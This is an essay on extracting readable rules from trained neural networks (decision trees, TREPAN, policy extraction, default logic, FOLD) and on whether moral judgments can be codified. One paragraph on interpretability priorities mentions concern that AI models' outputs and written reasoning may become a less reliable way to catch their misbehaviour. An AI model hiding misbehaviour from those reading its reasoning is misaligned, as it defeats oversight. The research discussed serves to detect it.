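Every ReLU network has an exact set of rules. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear formula in the inputs. We can therefore build a decision tree that tests whether each unit is on, layer by layer, and ends each branch with the formula for that pattern of active units.

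Take a network with two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network's output is h₁ − 2h₂, and it classifies the input as "yes" if the output exceeds 0.5. The tree first splits on whether a + b is greater than 1. If a + b is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is a + b, so the result is "yes" when a + b exceeds 0.5. If a + b is greater than 1, the output is 2 − (a + b), so the result is "yes" when a + b is below 1.5. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "yes if a + b is between 0.5 and 1.5".

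This form quickly becomes unreadable as networks grow. A single layer of 24 ReLU units has 16,777,216 conceivable on-off patterns. With eight inputs, geometry limits the number that can occur to 1,271,626, each with its own formula. A few further tests can shorten the tree if many branches end in the same classification, but this is not guaranteed. Networks with smooth units, which have no sharp switching point, can only be converted approximately.

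The tree needs the formulas at the ends of its branches when the network's output is a number. Wurm proves that no finite set of rules of the form "if the input is in this region, the output is in that range" can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output, unless that output is constant. For a yes-or-no output, a linear inequality at the end of each branch is enough. However, an exact tree that nobody could learn doesn't codify the network any more than its weights do.

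### Networks designed to be read as formulas

Some researchers avoid the translation by training networks that already have the form of a logical formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). A unit that adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 computes exactly this "and". If every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the thresholds have suitable values, a reader can copy the formula from the network with perfect fidelity.

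The difficulty moves from extracting rules to training the network, because ordinary training produces fractional weights, and forcing them to whole numbers can ruin the network's answers. Leandro ran ten trials on each of six data sets. The only formula that needed no approximation came from a single trial on MONK-3, an artificial problem of classifying cartoon robots. The formula uses one condition on body shape and one on jacket colour, and it classifies 97.2% of the 432 robots correctly, but average accuracy across the ten trials was 71.4%. With the same training method, nine of ten trials on heart-disease data reached whole-number weights, but average accuracy was 57.0%, slightly worse than calling every patient healthy. On breast-cancer data, none of the ten trials reached them.

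The formula's 2.8% error on MONK-3, which Leandro attributes to mislabelled cases, more likely comes from a missing exception. In the original definition of the problem, a robot with a green jacket and a sword belongs to the class even if its body shape would otherwise exclude it. This exception adds 12 of the 432 robots, or 2.8%. If the network never learned it, even an exact reading of the network would not recover it.

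Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, start from an ordinary trained network and work backwards from its output. Their method uses a decision-tree learner to predict the output from the last hidden layer's activity, which gives conditions such as "unit 0 is at or below −0.37". It then learns rules that predict each condition from the layer before, and continues until it reaches the inputs. The result is a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can run.

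On an artificial task whose answer depended on two of ten features, networks of five designs were right on 95.1–96.3% of cases and the extracted rules on 92.6–94%. On a harder version with three relevant features, the most accurate rules scored 83.4%, against 91.9% for their network. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the two accuracies, but with these scores the rules could agree with the network on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases. The programs also grow in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that people might find them hard to inspect. Still, the rules showed that few hidden units mattered, and Trieu and Son then reduced one network from 128 hidden units to 10 with no loss of accuracy.

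### Sparse features and circuits

The older methods work best when each unit represents one thing, and units in large language models often don't. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews attempts to reconstruct the algorithms inside such models. A model can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units, which is called superposition. One unit may then respond to several unrelated subjects, so a rule about when it switches on explains very little.

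Researchers separate the features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. A related tool, the transcoder, replaces a layer with a more readable substitute. Researchers then look for circuits, groups of components that together produce a particular behaviour, and test their explanation by changing the activity of those components.

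Some circuits amount to short rules. A component called an induction head implements the rule "if this word has occurred before, predict whatever followed it last time". If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies "Sally". This is the kind of internal evidence that opaque codification needs, but it explains only one of a great many behaviours. A circuit for moral verdicts would also need readable labels for its features, and a reader would still have to work out which acts activate a feature labelled "cruelty".

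Two leading groups have recently moved away from seeking complete explanations of networks. Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey writes that it now needs to detect and investigate misbehaviour in current models, and is concerned that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch it. With both teams working on other problems, a full set of rules for a large model is unlikely to appear soon, but this is little evidence about whether a small network trained only on moral cases has a compact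 set.

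## Building rules by querying the network

Researchers can also extract rules without inspecting a network's weights or working out what its hidden units mean. They feed cases to the trained network, record its outputs and fit a readable model, or surrogate, to the results. This approach is called pedagogical because the surrogate is taught by the network's outputs. It works for any system that can be queried.

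Querying the network also gets around a shortage of data. The Moral Case Classifier learned from cases a person had labelled, but once trained, it could label a million more with almost no extra effort. Researchers still have to decide which cases to ask about and what form the rules may take, and a bad choice of either can make a simple network look complicated.

### Growing a tree with TREPAN

Programs such as C4.5 run short of examples as the tree grows. Four yes-or-no questions divide the 303 heart patients into 16 groups of about 19, a small sample for choosing a fifth question. Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN to generate as many new cases as it needs, with the network as an oracle that labels any case. The algorithm works as follows:

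1. The network labels all the training examples, and its answers replace the original labels.
2. To choose a question at some point in the tree, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 cases that would reach that point. If it has too few training examples, it generates more by drawing each feature's value at random, following the feature's distribution in the training data and the answers already fixed on that branch.
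3. TREPAN picks the single condition that best separates the network's different answers.
4. It tries to improve this condition by turning it into an M-of-N question. Each step adds one condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. For example, "the motive was money" might become "at least one of these holds: the motive was money, the motive was revenge".
5. A branch ends in an answer once TREPAN is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the cases reaching it.
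6. TREPAN expands the other branches in order of priority and stops when the tree has 15 questions, the number in a complete tree four questions deep.

A branch's priority is reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is how often the branch's current answer matches the network's. Suppose 40% of cases reach one branch, where the answer matches 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it matches 50% of the time. Their priorities are 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second branch first.

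This order raises fidelity quickly, but it leaves rare exceptions until late. A branch that only 1% of cases reach cannot have a priority above 0.01, so the tree may hit its limit of 15 questions before TREPAN expands that branch.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on the heart data, two DNA problems (finding promoters and protein-coding regions) and the voting records of members of the US Congress.

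| Data set | Fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN questions (symbols) | C4.5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 (20.8) | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 (23.8) | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 (36.0) | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 (20.8) | 20.1 |

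On all four data sets, the tree that imitated the network was more accurate than the tree that C4.5 fitted to the correct labels, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter data. The protein-coding result is the most striking, because the imitating tree was slightly more accurate with ten questions than C4.5's tree was with 155.

The trees are less consistent in how well they describe their networks. On the heart data, the tree repeated about nine-tenths of its network's errors. The same calculation gives 83% for voting, 58% for protein coding and only 40% for promoters. Although the promoter tree predicts fairly well, it is a poor guide to where its network goes wrong.

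### Evolved rule sets and formulas

Other researchers search for a whole set of rules at once. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the network's answer. Over 200 generations, the program combines parts of the better rule sets and makes random changes, such as moving a threshold or deleting a condition. In some runs it also rewards rule sets for being shorter, favouring those that no other rule set beats on both agreement and number of conditions.

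The networks classified patients in three medical data sets. Kodavanti and colleagues trained them on cases with middling values and held back the extreme ones for a separate test. These are the results when the middle 80% of the data counted as familiar:

| Data set | Conditions, no reward for brevity | Accuracy | Conditions, brevity rewarded | Accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
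| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 94.7% | 1.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 90.0% | 7.0 | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 72.0% | 5.8 | 72.4% | 74.9% |

These scores measure accuracy on familiar test cases. The breast-cancer network classified all of those cases correctly, so a rule set's accuracy on them equals its fidelity to that network. Cutting the rules from about 39 conditions to one or two therefore caused no measurable loss of fidelity. The scores may be slightly too high, because Kodavanti and colleagues picked one rule set from each run by its accuracy on familiar data.

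On the extreme breast-cancer cases, however, the short rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules had captured general principles. The gap also means that the rules disagreed with the network on at least 16.6% of these cases, so their fidelity was at most 83.4%.

In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues pretended that the original data were lost and queried the network with random values between each feature's minimum and maximum. On real, familiar cases, the accuracy of the resulting rules fell from 94.7% to 92.7% for breast cancer and from 90.0% to 83.5% for heart disease. They think this happened because the network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and the rules used up conditions copying that behaviour. TREPAN's queries are more realistic but carry a similar risk, because TREPAN draws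 the features separately and can generate a patient whose age and test results would never occur together.

A surrogate can also be a formula. Linear regression fits only the coefficients of a formula whose shape is fixed, while symbolic regression also searches for the shape. Symbolic regression combines features through operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, and usually penalises longer formulas. It can help when a network combines features in a way that if-then rules express badly. For example, the height of Thrun's robot arm is a short sum of sines, which the search can find only if sine is among the allowed operations.

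### Fidelity at different sizes

Few studies measure fidelity at several sizes for the same network. Liu and Yang's comparison of stroke formulas provides only two points, one from a person and one from a language model. Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, report a wider range of sizes for networks that classify signals from a gamma-ray telescope:

| Method | Average number of rules | Fidelity |
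|---|---|---|
| Bern2Edge, strong penalty on overlapping rules | 24 | 94.6% |
| Bern2Edge, weak penalty | 44 | 91.8% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 89.4% |
| REM-D | 3,617 | 89.4% |
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 89.3% |

These methods all examine the network's internals, but comparing them reveals a problem that also affects query methods. In the comparison, fidelity falls as the number of rules grows. The best achievable fidelity can't fall this way, because a limit of 5,143 rules would still allow the more faithful set of 24.

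The three older methods in the table took their rules from an ordinary network, while Bern2Edge first trained a new network with units designed for rule extraction. Bern2Edge also passes any case that no rule covers to a small decision tree, and the rule counts do not appear to include that tree. The table is therefore good evidence that the older methods produced far more rules than this problem needs, but it does not show how fidelity changes with complexity for a single network.

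### Why trees cannot count cheaply

The form of the rules can matter as much as their number. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when most of d conditions hold, where d is odd. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) prove in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a decision tree reproducing this majority rule exactly needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, the points where branches end in an answer. That is at least 128 leaves for 15 conditions and 32,768 for 31.

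The proof counts the combinations that each leaf can cover. A branch can end in "yes" only after at least (d+1)/2 conditions have tested true, because otherwise the correct answer would be "no" if all the unchecked conditions were false. This leaves at most (d−1)/2 conditions unchecked, so each "yes" leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations. Since "yes" is correct for 2^(d−1) combinations, the tree needs at least 2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) "yes" leaves.

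The smallest exact tree is much larger than this minimum. The conditions are interchangeable, so the order of the questions doesn't affect the tree's size, and a branch can end only when one side has (d+1)/2 votes. Each way of reaching that point needs its own leaf, so the tree has 12,870 leaves for 15 conditions and about 601 million for 31.

A fixed priority order allows a much smaller tree. Clifford and colleagues consider principles that each favour one of two options or do not apply. The tree tests the principles in order of importance and returns the option favoured by the first one that applies. Each principle adds two leaves, and one more leaf handles cases that no principle covers, so d principles need 2d + 1 leaves. With 15 principles the tree has 31 leaves, and with 31 principles it has 63.

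Allowing small errors doesn't help ordinary trees much. If each of 15 conditions is true half the time, independently of the others, we can calculate the best fidelity to the majority rule for any limit on the number of questions per case:

| Questions allowed per case | Leaves | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 66.1% |
| 5 | 20 | 70.7% |
| 7 | 70 | 75.0% |
| 9 | 252 | 79.3% |
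| 11 | 924 | 83.9% |
| 13 | 3,432 | 89.5% |
| 15 | 12,870 | 100% |

The single M-of-N test "at least 8 of these 15 conditions hold" has perfect fidelity, but someone who tried only these trees might conclude that the network has no short rule. TREPAN can use such a test, although its step-by-step search may fail to find it. The same difficulty would arise with a network that weighs many contributory standards against each other, as Guarini thinks the Moral Case Classifier does.

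Clifford and colleagues also compared these ways of combining principles on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. With their improved principles, majority voting matched 64.6% of unseen choices, a priority order 62.5% and a learned decision tree 62.3%. The margins of error are about two points, so these differences are weak evidence. The tree's agreement with the other two methods is more informative. It agreed with the priority order on 95.5% of choices but with majority voting on only 83.7%, apparently because the limits on its size had pushed it towards a priority rule.

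### Copying a policy

Some networks choose a series of actions, each of which affects what situation comes next. Suppose a network drives a car down the middle of a lane, and we fit a tree to recordings of its driving. The recordings don't show what the network would do with the car halfway off the road, so if a small mistake by the tree takes the car to the edge, the tree may then make a worse mistake. To address this, we can let the tree drive, then query the network for the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reached.

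An algorithm called DAgger does this, and Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it for trees under the name VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, describes VIPER's loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The network drives in the first round, and the latest tree drives after that.
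2. Ask the network which action it would take in each state.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new tree to a sample that favours states where a wrong action is costly.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The weight of a state s in the sample is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The minimum is over all available actions. In the video game Pong, the weight is low while the ball is moving away, because almost any move is safe. It is high just before the ball arrives, when a wrong move loses the point.

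The weights matter because every disagreement counts equally towards fidelity. Bastani and colleagues construct a game with a maximum reward of T. The policy "always go left" disagrees with the network on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, but it earns nothing because it misses the one turn that matters. The policy "always go right" disagrees on a large share of steps, but its reward is less than one point below T.

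VIPER's trees played Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Their inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of pixels. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one, and after they lengthened the paddle slightly, they proved that the tree never loses. The proof doesn't apply to the network, which may act differently in some state that nobody sampled. A computer can check a tree of several hundred nodes much more easily than a person can learn it.

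A later paper, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that these trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well. One can detect this by raising the maximum depth until performance stops improving, as *MoËT* (2019) does with at least five trees at each depth. If performance levels off well below the network's, a bigger tree is unlikely to help.

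SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, instead selects states on the borderline between two actions, using scores for how much each feature influenced the network's choice. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to games with more than two actions by using the network to label each borderline state. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so they had only 36 examples for fitting a surrogate with 16 features.

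*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used every state from 1,000 runs of the network instead of only the borderline states. It fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression, which gives each action a weighted sum of the features and converts the sums into probabilities. The table shows how much of the network's return (its total reward in a game) each surrogate kept. PPO and DQN are two algorithms for training the network.

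| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression did badly because it treated the actions' numbers as quantities. If actions 2 and 16 both fit a situation, it may predict action 9, which could be unrelated to either.

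In the last row, higher fidelity came with lower return. The tree agreed with the DQN network on 78.0% of states and logistic regression on 73.0%, but logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary check. That makes sense if the goal is a good pilot. It makes less sense if the goal is to describe the network, because a surrogate that earns twice the network's return has clearly learned to do something else. The tree's poor return may partly reflect the drift that VIPER guards against, since ReShap takes examples only from the network's own runs.

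### Explaining one case or all of them

All of these surrogates are global, meaning one set of rules has to work for every case. A local surrogate explains the network's answer to a single case. The best-known local methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the case, records how the network's answers change and fits a linear formula to the results. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the output by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the output and averaging over every possible order.

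Local explanations can be accurate and still not reveal the rule. Suppose one network computes A AND B, another computes A OR B, and both features are true in the input being explained. SHAP adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. If features count as false until they are added, the AND network's output changes only when the second feature is added, and the OR network's only when the first is. Averaged over both orders, A and B each get half the credit in both networks, so SHAP's explanations are identical even though the rules differ.

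Local explanations can also easily treat the same reason differently in different cases, with one formula counting enjoyment in favour of an act of kindness and another counting it against an act of humiliation. Both formulas may describe the network correctly, but someone who wants a code still needs to know when enjoyment counts for an act and when it counts against it. Kodavanti and colleagues add that LIME can explain the same case differently when its random sample changes. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn more generally that explanations produced after training can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

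### Signs of a bad extraction

Several common failures leave traces in the scores or in the rules:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity is high on generated cases but lower on real ones | The queries combine features unrealistically | Query with real, unlabelled cases |
| Disagreements cluster in one kind of case | The size limit cut off a rare exception | Generate more cases of that kind |
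| Fidelity creeps up as the tree grows, and the same questions recur on many branches | The network counts or adds up features | M-of-N rules, a points system or a formula |
| A policy surrogate usually agrees with the network but earns little | It errs at critical moments or drifts into unfamiliar states | Collect states from the surrogate's own runs |
| The rules are more accurate than the network | They correct its mistakes | Check whether they repeat its errors |
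| Each extraction produces different rules | There were too few queries, or several rule sets fit about equally well | Use more queries and compare the rule sets' answers |

Other failures in ReShap don't appear in the scores. Networks trained with a third algorithm, A2C, chose the same action throughout their runs of Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. A tree with a single leaf matched them perfectly, but that match does not show how well the method works. The published tree diagrams include only the first three levels of questions, while the reported scores are for the full trees, so a reader who follows a diagram is using different rules from the ones Qian and colleagues tested.

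The third problem is the vocabulary of the rules. In Lunar Lander, the conditions refer to physical quantities such as vertical speed, so a reader can understand a rule that fires the main engine when the craft is falling too fast. In Ms. Pac-Man, the features are 16 numbers that another part of the network computes from the screen. A condition such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is easy to apply given the number, but a player can't learn from it what to look for in the maze.

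## Writing rules with exceptions

Limiting a tree's size tends to cut off rare exceptions, because each one needs its own branches. Exceptions can take up less space if we write the rules as defaults. A default, or defeasible rule, gives a conclusion that holds unless an exception applies, and exceptions can have their own exceptions.

### What nesting saves

The broken promise in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* fits this form. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's changing verdicts amount to one default with two levels of exception: breaking a promise is wrong, unless it saves a life, unless it also costs many more lives. This takes three conditions. Without "unless", we need separate rules:

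1. If an act breaks a promise and does not save a life, it is wrong.
2. If an act breaks a promise, saves a life and costs many more, it is wrong.
3. If an act breaks a promise, saves a life and does not cost many more, it is right.

These rules have eight conditions, but the comparison exaggerates how many conditions the default saves. If we only want to know which acts are wrong, we can drop rule 3 and shorten rule 2 to "breaks a promise and costs many more lives than it saves", which leaves four conditions. Some researchers also count each "unless" as a condition, which gives the default five.

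Nesting saves many conditions when a default has several exceptions with exceptions of their own. For instance, breaking a promise might be permissible if the other person released you from it, unless you pressured them into it. With five exceptions like this, the nested version has 11 conditions. A flat rule for "wrong" has to rule out all five exceptions, and each can fail in two ways (nobody released you, or somebody did so under pressure). The flat version therefore needs 2⁵ = 32 rules with six conditions each, or 192 conditions in total.

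A shorter flat list would include only the permissible broken promises, in five rules with three conditions each. But readers could judge the other cases only by assuming that every other broken promise is wrong, which is itself a default.

### Decision lists, default logic and ripple-down rules

Ronald Rivest introduced decision lists in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987). A decision list is a series of if-then rules that the reader checks from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Exceptions therefore come before the rules they limit:

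1. If the act breaks a promise and costs many more lives than it saves, it is wrong.
2. Otherwise, if it breaks a promise and saves a life, it is right.
3. Otherwise, if it breaks a promise, it is wrong.

Rivest proved that a program can learn such lists efficiently if each rule has at most a small, fixed number of conditions. The program finds a short rule whose matching examples all have the same answer, adds it to the list, removes those examples and repeats. It never has to undo a choice, because a list that fits all the examples also fits those that remain.

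Like trees, however, decision lists are poorly suited to counting. To reproduce "at least 8 of these 15 conditions hold", the first rule must check at least eight conditions, because fewer can't determine the answer.

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, handles exceptions by letting a new fact cancel an earlier conclusion, which ordinary logic never allows. One default might be "if X is a bird, and it is consistent to believe that X is not a penguin, conclude that X flies". We can then conclude that a bird called Polly flies, and withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Polly is a penguin.

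Defaults can also conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Reiter's logic allows either the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist or the conclusion that he wasn't, and gives no way to choose between them. A promise to meet a friend and a duty to help a stranger can conflict in the same way, so a moral code made of defaults also needs a way to rank them.

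Ripple-down rules build up exceptions one case at a time. Paul Compton and colleagues developed them in the late 1980s to maintain medical expert systems. When the system gets a case wrong, an expert attaches an exception to the rule responsible, using features that distinguish the new case from the one that prompted the rule. The exception applies only where the old rule would have applied, so it doesn't affect the rest of the system. Compton had noticed that experts rarely explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, they justify it against the alternatives someone has just suggested, which is all the method requires them to do.

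### Learning defaults from examples

The FOLD family of programs learns defaults without an expert. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017) introduced the original version, and *FOLD-R++* (2021) illustrates the approach with birds. Suppose two ordinary birds fly, while a cat and Polly the penguin do not. The program works as follows:

1. It starts from the rule "everything flies".
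2. It adds the condition that best separates the fliers from the rest. "Is a bird" excludes the cat but not Polly.
3. When no further condition helps, it swaps the two groups and looks for a rule that covers Polly but not the birds that fly.
4. It finds "is a penguin" and attaches this to the original rule as an exception.

The program can repeat the swap to find exceptions to exceptions. In *FOLD-SE*, Wang and Gupta (2022) present a later version that keeps the number of rules small even for large data sets. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) found that FOLD-SE produced fewer rules than FOLD-R++ and was slightly less accurate.

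*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) applies this kind of learner to convolutional networks, which classify images by passing them through many small pattern detectors called filters. Filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to whole objects, such as beds. NeSyFOLD records how strongly each of these filters responds to each training image and converts the response to "on" or "off". A version of FOLD-SE then learns rules from these on/off values, and the rules replace the rest of the network. To name a filter, the program finds the ten images that activate it most and checks which hand-labelled objects lie in the areas the filter responds to.

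The table combines these results with rule counts from an earlier workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also called *NeSyFOLD*. The conditions include references to exceptions.

| Images | Rules | Conditions | Fidelity | Rules' accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 12 | 28 | 93% | 92% | 97% |
| The same plus kitchens | 21 | 49 | 85% | 84% | 94% |
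| Five kinds of room | 52 | 131 | 67% | 64% | 85% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 134 | 418 | 75% | 75% | 98% |

NeSyFOLD's rules averaged 120 conditions across seven data sets, compared with 211 for ERIC, an older system that uses a method similar to a decision tree. The reported average fidelity is 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, but ERIC's average leaves out two data sets on which NeSyFOLD did well. On the five data sets that both averages include, NeSyFOLD is only slightly more faithful, at about 73% compared with 70% for ERIC.

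One set of rules in the workshop paper shows where the brevity comes from. It classifies an image as a kitchen if the filter "cabinet1" is on, with three exceptions:

- "cabinet4" and "cabinet8" are both off;
- "bed1" is on and "cabinet2" is off;
- a filter for countertops, toilets and sinks is on, and "cabinet5" and "cabinet6" are both off.

This takes 11 conditions, including the three references to exceptions. The exceptions can fail in two, two and three ways, so a flat version needs 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 rules with four conditions each, or 48 conditions in total.

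Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the rule to mean that a kitchen has cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The paraphrase is easier to read but isn't equivalent, because the program can still classify an image with a bed as a kitchen if "cabinet2" is on. The full set of rules classified 80% of test images correctly, but that score doesn't apply to the paraphrase.

A rule from an ordered list can also be misleading when read alone. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) reports a list of three rules that sorts bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with 99% accuracy. If there is a bed, the room is a bedroom. Otherwise, if certain kitchen objects are absent, it is a bathroom. Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, it is a kitchen. Read alone, the second rule would classify any image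 without those kitchen objects as a bathroom, including an image of a forest.

### Why the image rules lose fidelity

NeSyFOLD's fidelity fell from 93% to 67% as the number of room types rose from two to five, even though the rules grew from 28 conditions to 131, so brevity alone can't explain the drop. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute it to converting each filter's output to "on" or "off", which discards how strongly the filter responds. They trained networks whose filters were already close to fully on or off. Compared with an earlier method that also limited the number of active filters, average fidelity rose from 80% to 87% and the number of conditions fell from 36 to 17. This supports their explanation, but the method required a different network, so it doesn't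 describe the original one any better.

In another experiment, they trained the network's filters but not its ability to classify. The network was right on only 26% of images and the rules agreed with it on 24%, yet the rules were right on 79%. Rules fitted to the network's answers could hardly have scored so well, so FOLD must have learned from the correct labels. Zhou's distinction between copying a network and predicting well applies here. Giving FOLD the network's answers instead would better suit someone who wants to describe the network, and it might also raise fidelity.

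Sawant and Krejčí add that such rules often approximate the boundary between a network's classes without describing how the network computes it. NeSyFOLD's rules use the network's own filters but replace its later layers, so the rules could give the same answers as the network even if those layers don't apply defaults.

### Moral principles with open exceptions

In FOLD's rules, "not a penguin" counts as true whenever the program cannot prove that the bird is a penguin. The list of exceptions is closed, so anything not on it has no effect. Several philosophers have defended moral principles with exceptions, but most leave the list open.

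Mark Lance and Margaret Little, in *Defeasibility and the Normative Grasp of Context* (2004), defend generalisations about what happens in privileged conditions, which need not be the most common ones. Fish eggs develop into fish, although most are eaten before they do. Similarly, lying is normally wrong, but bluffing in a game whose players have agreed to it is not. The case for treating such a default as more than a rule of thumb is that it explains its exceptions. We understand why the bluff is acceptable by seeing how the game differs from ordinary conversation. A particularist can reply that recognising which conditions are privileged, and which departures from them matter, takes moral judgment. Lance and Little largely agree, since they regard this as a skill. Their generalisations may explain moral verdicts well without being a code that someone lacking the skill could apply.

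John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) comes closest to a codification. Horty adds priorities to Reiter's logic, so that a stronger default defeats a weaker one. In Dancy's example of the drug that swaps red and blue, one default lets us infer "is red" from "looks red", and a stronger one lets us infer "is blue" from "looks red and I took the drug". Since general rules can produce the reversal, Horty concludes that holism about reasons does not establish particularism. The promise can be handled the same way, by ranking saving a life above keeping one's word, and preventing a much greater loss of life above both.

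The particularist replies to Horty that somebody has to set the priorities, and that the right ranking may change from case to case. Horty's system allows further defaults about the ranking. This answers the objection if a manageable number of them is enough, but we can't determine from the logic whether it is.

In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009), Pekka Väyrynen instead proposes hedged principles, each of which applies only where the feature that explains its moral force is present. Suppose that breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays trust that the promiser freely invited. Then the principle doesn't cover a promise made at gunpoint, even if nobody has listed guns as an exception. One finite statement covers exceptions that its author never thought of, which is a good reason to call it a real principle. But people who apply it have to decide whether the promiser "freely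 invited" trust, and a particularist will say that the moral judgment happens in that decision.

Richard Holton's *Principles and Particularisms* (2002) adds to moral arguments the premise "that's it", meaning that no further consideration overturns the verdict. This argument, for example, is valid: "This act breaks a promise; breaking a promise is wrong if that's it; that's it; so this act is wrong." If we learn that the act saved a life, "that's it" becomes false, and we need a new principle that mentions the life. Holton argues that such principles help justify verdicts, but he accepts that perhaps no finite set of them is enough for all of morality. The particularist's objection is strongest here, because we can't know that nothing else matters unless we know what could matter.

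All rules take some judgment to apply, even "if there is a bed, it is a bedroom". But the exception "unless something more important is at stake" has the same defect as the rule "do what a good person would do", because only someone who could reach the verdict without it can apply it. The exception "unless it saves a life" usually avoids this problem.

An open exception also makes fidelity hard to interpret. People who use such a rule to predict a network's verdicts may succeed because their own moral judgments match those verdicts, even if the rule doesn't help them. Researchers could check this by asking a second group to predict the same verdicts without the rule. If that group does equally well, the first group's success is no evidence that the rule describes the network.

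### Telling exceptions from memorised cases

Closed lists have a different weakness, because anyone can bring a rule's fidelity to 100% on a fixed set of cases by adding an exception for every mistake. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) explains that FOLD does this with examples it treats as noise, listing each one individually. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) says that the swapping step in a related program separates such noise from real exceptions.

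Later versions set a minimum number of examples for each rule. Padalkar and colleagues used 0.5% of the training data, which is 60 images for three classes of 4,000 training images each. This prevents the program from memorising single images, but it would also remove a genuine exception that applied to only 50 images.

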